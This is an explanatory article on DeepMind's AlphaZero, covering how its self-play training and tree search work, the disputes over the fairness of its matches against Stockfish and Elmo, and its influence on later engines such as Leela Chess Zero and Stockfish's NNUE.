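# AlphaZero: how one program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself

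## How did AlphaZero learn three games from their rules?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, introduced it in December 2017. To learn each game, the program started from the rules and random moves, then improved through self-play, generating its own training data by playing millions of games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it had beaten the chess program Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and an earlier DeepMind program for Go. Their fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in the journal *Science* a year later and described new matches and a longer training run for Go.

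### Chess engines before AlphaZero

A chess program, or engine, needs a way to judge a position and a way to look ahead from it. The 2017 version of Stockfish scored a position with a weighted sum of features that matter to strong players, such as material, pawn structure, king safety and the mobility of the pieces. Programmers chose these features and set their weights, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

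Stockfish looked ahead using alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the engine has found a move for White that keeps the game level and is now examining a second move. If the first Black reply it examines wins White's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without looking at other replies, because Black needs only one good reply. Stockfish's developers had added many refinements specific to chess, including rules of thumb about which captures to examine first. The engine could also use an opening book, a stored set of prepared opening moves, and tables of perfect play for endgames with six pieces or fewer. Elmo had a similar design for shogi. Adapting such an engine to another game meant redoing much of this work.

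Several chess programs had already learned from self-play. One was Giraffe, the subject of a 2015 master's thesis by Matthew Lai, who later worked on AlphaZero. Giraffe played at a level comparable to international masters. But its inputs included handcrafted maps of attacked and defended squares, and it still used alpha-beta search, as did the other learning chess programs that Silver and colleagues review in the preprint.

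### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero's design came from earlier work on Go. The first AlphaGo, which defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used one neural network to propose moves and another, the value network, to estimate who would win. The first network learned initially by imitating human experts. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) lists three limits of that program: it could play only Go, it needed human games for its initial training, and its value network received some handcrafted Go features.

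In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which no longer used human games or handcrafted features. DeepMind (2017) said it made this change because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

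The same paper tested whether human games would have helped. The researchers trained a second network of identical design to predict moves from a database of human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and finished much stronger. The comparison was made only in Go and with this design.

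### How the program chooses a move

AlphaZero uses one neural network in place of the handcrafted evaluation:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position. The output p is the policy, a probability for each possible move. The output v is the value, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. In chess, the network receives the position as 119 grids of eight by eight squares. Most mark where each type of piece stands now and stood in the seven previous positions, and the rest encode facts such as castling rights. The policy covers 4,672 possible moves, legal or not. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others.

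Playing the network's most probable move works reasonably well, but AlphaZero chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which extends a tree of possible moves one simulation at a time and averages the values it finds. In training it ran 800 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, giving a value and a set of move probabilities. The program then uses the value to update the average for every move on the path, reversing the sign at alternate levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's value.

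At each step down the tree, the program must pick a move to follow. The rule that AlphaZero inherited from AlphaGo Zero is to take the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average value of the simulations that have passed through the move so far.
- P is the probability that the policy gives the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have already taken the move.
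- ΣN is the total of those counts over all moves from the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets against the results so far.

The second term is large for a move that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried two moves from a position. Move A has P = 0.6, N = 50 and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 2 and Q = 0.15. ΣN is 52, and its square root is about 7.21. Move A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 7.21 / 51, or about 0.19. Move B scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 7.21 / 3, or about 0.39. The remaining probability of 0.3 is spread evenly over thirty untried moves. AlphaZero gives an untried move a Q of 0, according to the *Alphazero Primer* by the developers of Lc0, an open-source engine based on the algorithm, so each of the thirty scores about 0.07. The search therefore tries B next, although the policy gives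 A six times the probability. If that simulation returns −0.3, B's average drops to 0 and its score to about 0.18, just below A's, so the next simulation goes back to A.

In the *Science* version, c rises slowly as a position collects visits. Straka (2024) gives the formula in a set of university lecture slides, *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, and remarks that DeepMind published no experiments to support its constants. In training, c starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

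Averaging also suits a neural network better than alpha-beta search does, because a network's estimates contain errors, some of them large. Alpha-beta search looks for the best line for each side, so a single badly overrated position can decide its result. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel such errors out. Silver and colleagues offer this in the preprint as a reason the combination may work, but the explanation came after the fact, since chess programs using older forms of MCTS had been much weaker than alpha-beta engines.

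### How the network learns

After the 800 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If three legal moves received 560, 160 and 80 visits, then π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). These search probabilities usually pick out better moves than the raw policy, because the search looks ahead to the positions that follow each move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the current position so that every legal move has some chance of being tried.

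The game goes on in this way, with the same network playing both sides, until the rules end it. The result z is +1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game now comes with two lessons attached: the search probabilities π and the final result z. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the second penalises a policy that differs from the search probabilities. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data. The c in this third term is a small constant unrelated to the c in the search.

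Suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, while the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is 0.8², or 0.64. Suppose also that the search gave π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) where the policy had given p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The second term, with natural logarithms, is about 0.89. The two terms add up to about 1.53, before the third, the regularisation term, is included. Training cannot reduce the second term below about 0.80, its value when the policy is identical to π. The adjustment raises v towards 1 and the first move's probability from 0.5 towards 0.7.

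The updated network then guides the search in new games. At first its outputs are close to noise, and the only reliable information comes from finished games. As the value estimates improve, the search picks better moves. Those moves become the training targets for the policy, and a better policy directs later searches to more useful lines.

### What changed from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough because every Go game had a winner under the rules it used. AlphaZero instead estimates the expected result, which also accounts for draws.

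A Go position is also equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. In chess and shogi, pawns move in only one direction, and castling in chess differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero doesn't use symmetry in any game. It gave up this advantage in Go but still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero in the *Science* match.

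The third change simplified the training. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. AlphaZero kept one network, updated it continually, and always generated games with the latest weights. Finally, DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, with few exceptions. The only exception mentioned in the preprint is the amount of exploration noise. The *Science* paper adds the schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights.

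The "one program" in the headlines is a single learning procedure, which DeepMind ran once for each game to train a separate network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### Hours of training, and what filled them

In chess, AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four hours of a nine-hour training run. Training was this fast because DeepMind ran many chips in parallel, with 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, just to generate the games. They produced 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second. One TPU would have needed about five years to do the same. The network trained for 700,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, or nearly 2.9 billion positions counting repeats.

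The two papers agree on chess and shogi but not on Go.

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, full training | 9 hours, 44 million games | 9 hours, 44 million games |
| Shogi, full training | 12 hours, 24 million games | 12 hours, 24 million games |
| Go, full training | 34 hours, 21 million games | 13 days, 140 million games |
| Go, time to pass the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps |
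| TPUs generating games | 5,000 first-generation | 5,000 first-generation |
| TPUs training the networks | 64 second-generation | 16 second-generation |

Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, compared the two papers' figures for Go and asked whether the difference was a misprint. A second training run is more likely. The figures within each paper are consistent, with both Go entries in the preprint working out at about 20,600 steps an hour and those in *Science* at between 2,200 and 2,500. The settings also changed. The preprint gives a starting learning rate of 0.2 for all three games, while the pseudocode that DeepMind released with the *Science* paper, quoted in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), starts Go at 0.02. The later run also generated about 200 games for every training step, against 30 in the earlier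 one. The main text of the *Science* paper does not explain the change. The drop from 64 to 16 training chips cannot be the only cause, because the chess and shogi times stayed the same.

Anyone who quotes "hours" for AlphaZero should therefore say which game is meant. For Go the better-documented figure is nearly two weeks.

### How blank was the slate?

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". In a post accompanying the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, wrote that it had "no in-built domain knowledge but the basic rules of the game". The preprint is more exact, and it lists what the designers did build in:

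- The inputs and outputs of the network have the shape of the board's grid.
- The program has perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
- The rules also shape the encoding of positions and moves, including castling, repetition, promotion and the return of captured pieces in shogi.
- The typical number of legal moves in each game sets the scale of the exploration noise.
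- Chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws.

The program had to learn that a queen is worth more than a knight and that an exposed king is in danger, because neither fact is on the list.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the list too short. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats cognition as a function of four things: innate algorithms, innate forms of representation, innate knowledge and experience. AlphaZero and its Go predecessors had a good deal of the first three, while a blank slate would have almost none. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search, none of which was learned from experience. They also chose convolutional layers, a network structure that looks for the same local pattern everywhere on the board. Even the decision to use symmetry in Go but not in chess reflected human knowledge of the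 games.

Marcus compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. It was given no rules and used no tree search. He argues that the Atari system was much closer to a blank slate and probably could not have mastered Go unaltered. If so, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from structure that the Atari system lacked. His claim about Go is conjecture, because he had no results from such a test and only suspected that DeepMind had tried it and failed.

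DeepMind's own measurements give him better support. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about three games in four. The same network without any search rated 3,055, so over 2,000 points depended on a search procedure that people had designed. When the researchers trained different network designs on the same self-play data, a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Even without search, the network was rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, at 3,144, so the learned part also mattered considerably.

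Much of the disagreement is about what *tabula rasa* means. The *Science* paper defines it as learning without "domain-specific human knowledge or data", and offers the success of one algorithm in several games as evidence. By that definition, tree search does not count against the claim, because it is no more specific to chess than to shogi. Convolution is arguably a better test, because it suits Go better than chess. In Go, local patterns keep much of their meaning across the board, while in chess a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its rank. AlphaZero succeeded in both games with the same kind of network, which is good evidence that the design was not specific to Go. It is weaker evidence about learning in general because, as Marcus rightly points out, all three games have two players, no chance and no hidden information.

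Marcus also complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game and relied on programmers to supply them. DeepMind addressed this with a new system, MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learns a model that predicts the reward, the policy and the value, then searches with that model instead of the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected that a system able to handle both board games and video games would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier programs, but MuZero handled both without using the rules in its search. Programmers still wrote the tree search, so his objection to that part still holds.

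## How much stronger than Stockfish was AlphaZero, and was the match fair?

DeepMind first tested AlphaZero's chess in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, then about a year old. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three with Black. Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish searched on 64 parallel threads and had a 1 GB hash table, the memory that stores positions already searched. Silver and colleagues printed ten of the games in the preprint, all AlphaZero wins.

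Chess programmers and grandmasters soon objected that these conditions had held Stockfish back. In early 2018 DeepMind ran a longer match, with many conditions copied from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a public competition between chess programs. AlphaZero won again, but by a smaller margin.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each side | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
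| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |

### Time, memory and threads

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, made the most detailed complaint in a statement that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. He said the result by itself was "not particularly meaningful" and expected many more draws under normal conditions.

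Romstad first objected to the fixed time of one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, and the fixed time made that work useless. The 2018 match removed this handicap by letting Stockfish manage its own time. The match used the time limits of the TCEC Season 9 final, as Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team pointed out in *Alphazero news*.

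He also thought the hash table was much too small for so many threads. An engine often reaches the same position by different sequences of moves, and the table saves it from searching that position again. In *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread Lejeune began on the computer chess forum TalkChess, the programmer Gary Linscott estimated how quickly the table would fill. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second, and each entry takes 10 bytes. If the engine stored every position, it would write 700 MB a second, filling the 1 GB table in about 1.4 seconds and overwriting it about 42 times a minute. Linscott called the setting "a pretty serious error" and suggested 32 or 64 GB.

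Another programmer, H. G. Muller, replied that the effect was probably small. By his rule of thumb, an engine loses little strength until it has overfilled its table tenfold, which would take about 14 seconds here. After that, it loses 5 to 8 Elo points for each doubling of memory it lacks. A minute's search goes about two doublings beyond that point, so Stockfish would lose 10 to 16 points. Muller's rule doesn't cover Linscott's other worry, that 64 threads were competing for the same gigabyte, and neither man had measured the effect.

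Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish had a 32 GB hash table in 2018, the lower of Linscott's two figures. By the same arithmetic, Stockfish would fill it in about 53 seconds at 60 million positions a second. The new time limits allow nearly three minutes a move on average in a 70-move game, so Stockfish would overwrite the table about three times per move, well inside Muller's limit. Stockfish also had tables of perfect endgame play.

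Romstad said nobody had tested Stockfish much with anything like 64 threads. DeepMind switched to the TCEC arrangement of one thread per core, using 44 cores. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the hardware as two 22-core Intel Xeon processors running at 2.2 GHz. The published search speeds can't show whether the change helped. Stockfish's speed fell from 70 million to 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero's from 80,000 to 60,000, but Lai believed that the earlier figures came only from the starting position, while the later ones covered every move of the games.

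### An old version without an opening book

Stockfish improves continually, and Lejeune estimated the development version of December 2017 was about 40 Elo points stronger than version 8. He thought a current version with a bigger hash table, normal time limits and an opening book would be about 100 points stronger in all, enough to equal AlphaZero.

DeepMind tested part of this by playing a further match against the development version of 13 January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9. AlphaZero won again, and Pete reports that DeepMind described the results as virtually identical to those against version 8. That is a little surprising, because a gain of 40 points should have removed most of the lead in the 2018 match. Improvements against similar engines may not carry over fully to such a different opponent. By the time the *Science* paper appeared, Stockfish 10 was out, and McGourty (2018),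 in *AlphaZero really is that good*, thought this version might do better. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, thought AlphaZero would probably lose to it under TCEC conditions, but DeepMind published no match that could settle the question.

Kaufman had also objected in 2017 that Stockfish played without an opening book. He said AlphaZero had in effect built its own book through self-play, so a fairer opponent would have had a good one too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura went further and called the match "dishonest", although he didn't think a book would have changed the winner. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (Klein, 2017) quotes both men. Nakamura was sure that "God himself could not beat Stockfish 75 percent of the time" with White unless Stockfish was handicapped. The 75% is AlphaZero's share of the points with White, from winning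 half of those games and drawing the other half.

Whether AlphaZero really had an opening book is debatable. It stored no list of opening moves, and Eelco de Groot argued in Lejeune's thread that what it had learned was closer to pattern recognition, which any engine's evaluation may use. But the printed games give some support to Kaufman and Nakamura. Three of the ten reach the same position after White's eleventh move, in a line of the Queen's Indian Defence where White has given up a pawn. Stockfish lost all three as Black, and a varied book could have steered it into other lines.

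The preprint also reports 100 games from each of twelve popular human openings, which meant Stockfish didn't have to find the first moves itself. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, scoring 61% of the points compared with 64% in the main match. So Stockfish could win games even in 2017, but help with the opening narrowed the gap only slightly.

In 2018 DeepMind gave Stockfish a strong opening book called Cerebellum. In a forum exchange reproduced in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), Lai explained the choice by saying that critics would have found fault with any book and that Stockfish itself had generated this one. AlphaZero still won the match, but Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White. The book may not account for all of these wins, because AlphaZero had to randomise its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating games, and Silver and colleagues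 note that this also caused some of its losses.

Another match started from the 50 opening positions used in the 2016 TCEC final, and each program played 50 games with each colour from each position. AlphaZero also won this match convincingly. Both programs evaluated many of the positions as unbalanced, and both lost more games as a result. McGourty identifies AlphaZero's games with Black in this match as one of the few places where it looked vulnerable.

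### Four TPUs against 44 cores

Nakamura also complained about the hardware, telling Doggers that AlphaZero was using "the Google super computer" while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop. He was confusing training with play. DeepMind used thousands of TPUs to train the program but only four in the match, and Stockfish's 64-thread machine was much more powerful than a laptop. The Register's *Checkmate* reported a better argument from José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, who pointed out that engines in TCEC compete on the same processor. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", because AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody outside Google could buy.

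Both programs had 44 CPU cores in the 2018 match, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs. Silver and colleagues answer that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, and that Stockfish cannot use TPUs or graphics cards. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many CPU cores would be a fair match for four TPUs. Price, electricity use and arithmetic operations per second would each give a different answer, and the two sides had no agreed way to choose between them.

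The best available evidence of how much stronger AlphaZero was comes from matches in which DeepMind cut AlphaZero's time while Stockfish kept its full three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's, but it lost with a thirtieth.

Giving a program a tenth of the time is roughly like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. In DeepMind's blog post, Silver and colleagues wrote that a first-generation TPU is about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale, though they warned that the two designs are not directly comparable. By that estimate, a tenth of the speed of AlphaZero's four TPUs is less than half the speed of one Titan V. If these rough conversions hold, AlphaZero could have beaten Stockfish 8 on a powerful home computer with a good graphics card. Kaufman had asked how AlphaZero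 would do on a normal PC, but the published matches don't show how it would do on one without such a card.

### From scores to Elo points

The Elo scale converts a share of the points, E, into a rating difference, D:

D = 400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

A draw counts as half a point. In 2017 AlphaZero scored 28 + 36 = 64 points out of 100, which gives a lead of about 100 Elo. In 2018 it scored 155 + 419.5 = 574.5 out of 1,000, a lead of about 52 Elo.

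Both numbers look small for matches in which Stockfish hardly won a game, because draws pull the score towards 50% however one-sided the other games are. With 839 draws in 1,000 games, even a player who won every other game would have come out only about 56 Elo points ahead, close to AlphaZero's 52. Counting only the 161 games that had a winner, AlphaZero scored 96%, which would correspond to about 565 points. The lower figure is the right one for predicting the score of another match under the same conditions, but it is a poor guide to how often one program outplayed the other. Thinking time gives another measure of the gap, since Stockfish needed between 10 and 30 times as much as AlphaZero to score evenly.

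DeepMind changed the time limits, the hash table, the number of threads and the endgame tables all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall in AlphaZero's Elo lead from 100 points to 52. The 48-point difference therefore can't be read as the effect of unfair conditions. Both sides also had far longer to think. Longer thinking tends to produce better play and more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. More draws alone would shrink the Elo gap, even if neither program had gained on the other. But in the preprint's tests, AlphaZero had benefited more than Stockfish from extra time, which should have widened the gap.

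If every game were independent, the 95% range for AlphaZero's lead would be about 68 to 134 Elo points in the 2017 match and 44 to 60 in the 2018 match. The ranges don't overlap, so the drop is probably not just chance. But the repeated opening shows that the 100 games in 2017 were not fully independent, so the range for that match should be wider.

The critics were therefore right that the first match was a poor measure of AlphaZero's lead. AlphaZero was still stronger than Stockfish 8 under normal conditions, though some had expected the two to be equal.

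### What outsiders could check

DeepMind ran all of these matches itself. It never released the program or its trained networks, and Camacho-Collados complained in 2017 that outsiders could not test the claims. He also objected that DeepMind had shown only games that AlphaZero won. DeepMind told The Register that it could not comment while the paper was under peer review.

The *Science* paper partly addressed his concerns. DeepMind released 210 chess games, 110 from the main match and 100 from the TCEC openings, including some that AlphaZero lost. It did not release the games against the opening book, which one member of TalkChess had been waiting a year to see. Another member, Daniel Shawul, said many people would not be satisfied with in-house testing, however fair the conditions were supposed to be. Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's systems to release without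 a lot of work, and that the published pseudocode was enough for others to reproduce the method. People could use the open-source engine Lc0 to test how well that method worked, but not to confirm the scores in DeepMind's own matches.

### Shogi and Go

AlphaZero's lead was much larger in shogi than in chess. In 2017 it beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, a difference of about 400 Elo points. In 2018 it won 91.2% of all games and 98.2% of those in which it moved first. Draws are rare in shogi, so they obscure little of the difference in strength. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, AlphaZero still won 46% of the games.

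Shogi programmers and enthusiasts raised many of the same objections as the chess community. Elmo, too, had only 1 GB of hash memory in 2017. DeepMind had also switched off its entering-king rule, which lets a tournament player claim a win after bringing the king safely into the far end of the board with enough pieces. Some questioned the setting that made Elmo resign. Others pointed out that Elmo, the world champion in May 2017, was already out of date. It had finished outside the top five in a major Japanese tournament that November.

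For the *Science* paper, DeepMind raised Elmo's hash memory to 32 GB. It also ran two more matches, one at the faster time limits of the world championship and one against another strong program, Aperyqhapaq. AlphaZero won both by a wide margin. The argument about hardware continued, as it did in chess. In *The Stockfish of shogi* (2020), another TalkChess thread, one participant argued that a newer shogi engine was really the stronger program if it got equally good results on much weaker hardware.

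Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the search program that Elmo used, noted that in the preprint AlphaZero's rating stopped rising at most 100 to 200 points above Elmo's. He expected other programs to catch up within a year or two. The match implied a gap of 400 points, but Isozaki's figure comes from the training graph, for which the programs had only one second per move.

The evidence that AlphaZero was stronger is weaker in Go. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 in 2017 and won 61% of the games in 2018, which correspond to leads of about 70 and 78 Elo points. The 2017 result is barely distinguishable from an even match, because the margin of error for 100 games is nearly ten percentage points. AlphaZero also played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days and 700,000 steps. DeepMind's strongest version had trained for 40 days and 3.1 million steps, and neither paper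 reports a match against it.

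## What did AlphaZero change in chess?

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the program influenced chess mainly through DeepMind's papers and a couple of hundred published games. Engine programmers responded first, and the results can be seen in the records of public tournaments. AlphaZero's effect on human players is much harder to measure.

### An open copy of the method

On 9 January 2018, five weeks after the AlphaZero preprint, Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero on TalkChess. Linscott was a Stockfish programmer who had criticised the small hash table in the 2017 match. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, he adapted it from Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open-source Go program, and aimed to follow DeepMind's papers using distributed training. The engine is usually called Leela or Lc0.

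Linscott didn't have 5,000 TPUs, so volunteers supplied the games. Each volunteer's computer downloaded the latest network, ran games in which it played itself, and sent them to a server, which used them to train the next version. An early appeal on the chess site Lichess, *Help LCZero become the strongest chess engine on Earth*, put Leela at about the strength of an international master. By June 2025 Leela had played over 2.5 billion training games, at about a million a day. At that rate, volunteers would need about six weeks to produce the 44 million games that DeepMind's chips played in nine hours.

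Leela improved quickly but unevenly. In April 2018 the chess writer Albert Silver (2018) put its rating in *Leela Chess Zero* at about 2700 on good hardware, which would be an elite grandmaster's level. The same month it entered the lowest division of TCEC and lost 25 of its 28 games, with its only win coming when the opposing program crashed. By February 2019 it had reached the TCEC superfinal, a 100-game match for the title, and lost to Stockfish by one point. It won the next season's superfinal in May 2019 by 53.5 to 46.5.

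A score of 53.5% corresponds to a lead of about 24 Elo points, and the margin of error for those 100 games includes an even match. Together, the four superfinals that Leela and Stockfish played between February 2019 and July 2020 are more informative. Each engine won two, and Leela scored 202 of the 400 points. So Leela took a little over a year to catch up with Stockfish.

Leela's results are the best independent evidence for DeepMind's central claim. Leela also started from the rules alone, and it reached the level of the best traditional engine in matches that DeepMind didn't run. But these results provide little evidence about how quickly AlphaZero learned, and Leela was not a strict replication. Its developers adopted details from the *Science* paper that made it stronger and added ideas of their own.

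In 2022 the Leela Chess Zero team replaced AlphaZero's convolutional design with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The team's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that each convolutional step carries information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs at least seven steps to connect a piece on h8 with a1, in the opposite corner. A transformer can connect any two squares in one step. The team's strongest transformer was nearly 300 Elo points better than its strongest convolutional network when both chose moves from the policy alone, and it had fewer parameters and needed less computation. Monroe (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reports that the new design significantly outperforms AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation.

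These results bear out the earlier doubt about how well convolution suits chess.

### Stockfish gets a neural network

On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network very different from AlphaZero's. Yu Nasu had invented this kind of network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), for computer shogi in 2018, and programmers then adapted it to chess.

NNUE estimates the value of a position but doesn't propose moves. Its first layer adds up a set of numbers for each piece on its current square. After most moves, the engine can subtract the numbers for the old square and add those for the new one instead of recalculating the whole sum. The remaining layers are small. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate positions fast enough for alpha-beta search, which Stockfish kept.

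Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two large tests against the handcrafted evaluation. The network gained about 93 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games on one thread, and about 89 over 40,000 somewhat slower games on eight threads. The margin of error was about two points in each. When Stockfish 12 came out with the network that September, the Stockfish team expected it to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. (In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.)

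These gains also show that a small, fast neural network can work extremely well with alpha-beta search, as it does in Stockfish. The preprint suggested that MCTS suits a neural network better than alpha-beta does, which may be true of a large, slow network.

AlphaZero influenced the original NNUE indirectly at most. The developers trained the first networks on evaluations of millions of positions searched to a moderate depth, not by AlphaZero's self-play method. The connection became much closer in 2021, when Leela's team supplied billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. The Stockfish developers combined these with billions of their own to train the network for Stockfish 14. They also enlarged and redesigned the network, so that version's improvement can't be credited to Leela's data alone.

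Stockfish has relied on Leela more heavily since then. Its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in July 2023, and they called Leela's open data "essential" for training when they announced version 17. The training tools for version 18 can handle more than 100 billion positions of Leela data, according to Stockfish's release notes. For version 19, released in September 2026, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish thus learns to judge positions from an engine built on AlphaZero's method, but still searches in the traditional way.

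### Which engine leads in 2026?

Stockfish now leads, at least in standard chess. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it beat Reckless, a relative newcomer, by 59 points to 41 in the superfinal of Season 29, which ended in April 2026. It was Stockfish's twelfth TCEC season title in a row. Leela finished third in the league that decides who reaches the superfinal.

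Leela had been the usual runner-up. It played Stockfish in nine superfinals between the adoption of NNUE and the end of 2025, lost them all, and scored 401 of the 900 points. That put it about 38 Elo points behind Stockfish, whereas the two had been nearly equal in their four earlier matches. NNUE probably explains much of the difference, but both engines and their hardware also changed over those years.

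The rating lists show a closer contest in chess variants. CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines, publishes a list for Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled order. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Reckless 4101 points there, Stockfish 18 4093 and Leela 4080, with overlapping margins of error. In Chess324, another shuffled variant, Stockfish 18 leads Reckless by seven points. Neither list yet included Stockfish 19, which Stockfish's developers found to be up to 44 points stronger than version 18. In standard chess, CCRL ranks Stockfish first among engines that run on ordinary processors, at about 3650 points.

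The old argument about hardware has also returned. In the February forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) asked whether it was fair for Stockfish to use 512 processor threads in TCEC while Leela had eight graphics cards. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that the cards were rated at 4,600 watts in total, against 720 for Stockfish's processors, and also cost more. He could think of no measure by which the conditions favoured Stockfish. Andrew Grant said that in Chess.com's separate championship, where the hardware had stayed the same for years, Leela had fallen from contending for first place to about fifth in the rapid events. This is good evidence that its rivals moved ahead because of better software rather than better hardware.

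### How AlphaZero played

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, studied AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019), including many that DeepMind had not published. They describe a program that gives up material for lasting advantages, such as more active pieces or an exposed enemy king. It often advances a rook's pawn, the pawn nearest the edge of the board, to take squares away from the king. It may then spend many moves restricting the king and its defenders before attacking directly.

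One of the ten games in the preprint has all of these features. It began with the line of the Queen's Indian Defence mentioned earlier, in which AlphaZero, playing White, gives up a pawn. AlphaZero advanced its h-pawn on moves 31, 36 and 42, reaching h6, near Black's castled king. Stockfish took a second pawn, but its queen then had to retreat to the corner square h8. Black's own king and a pawn blocked two of the queen's ways out, and White's h-pawn guarded the third, g7.

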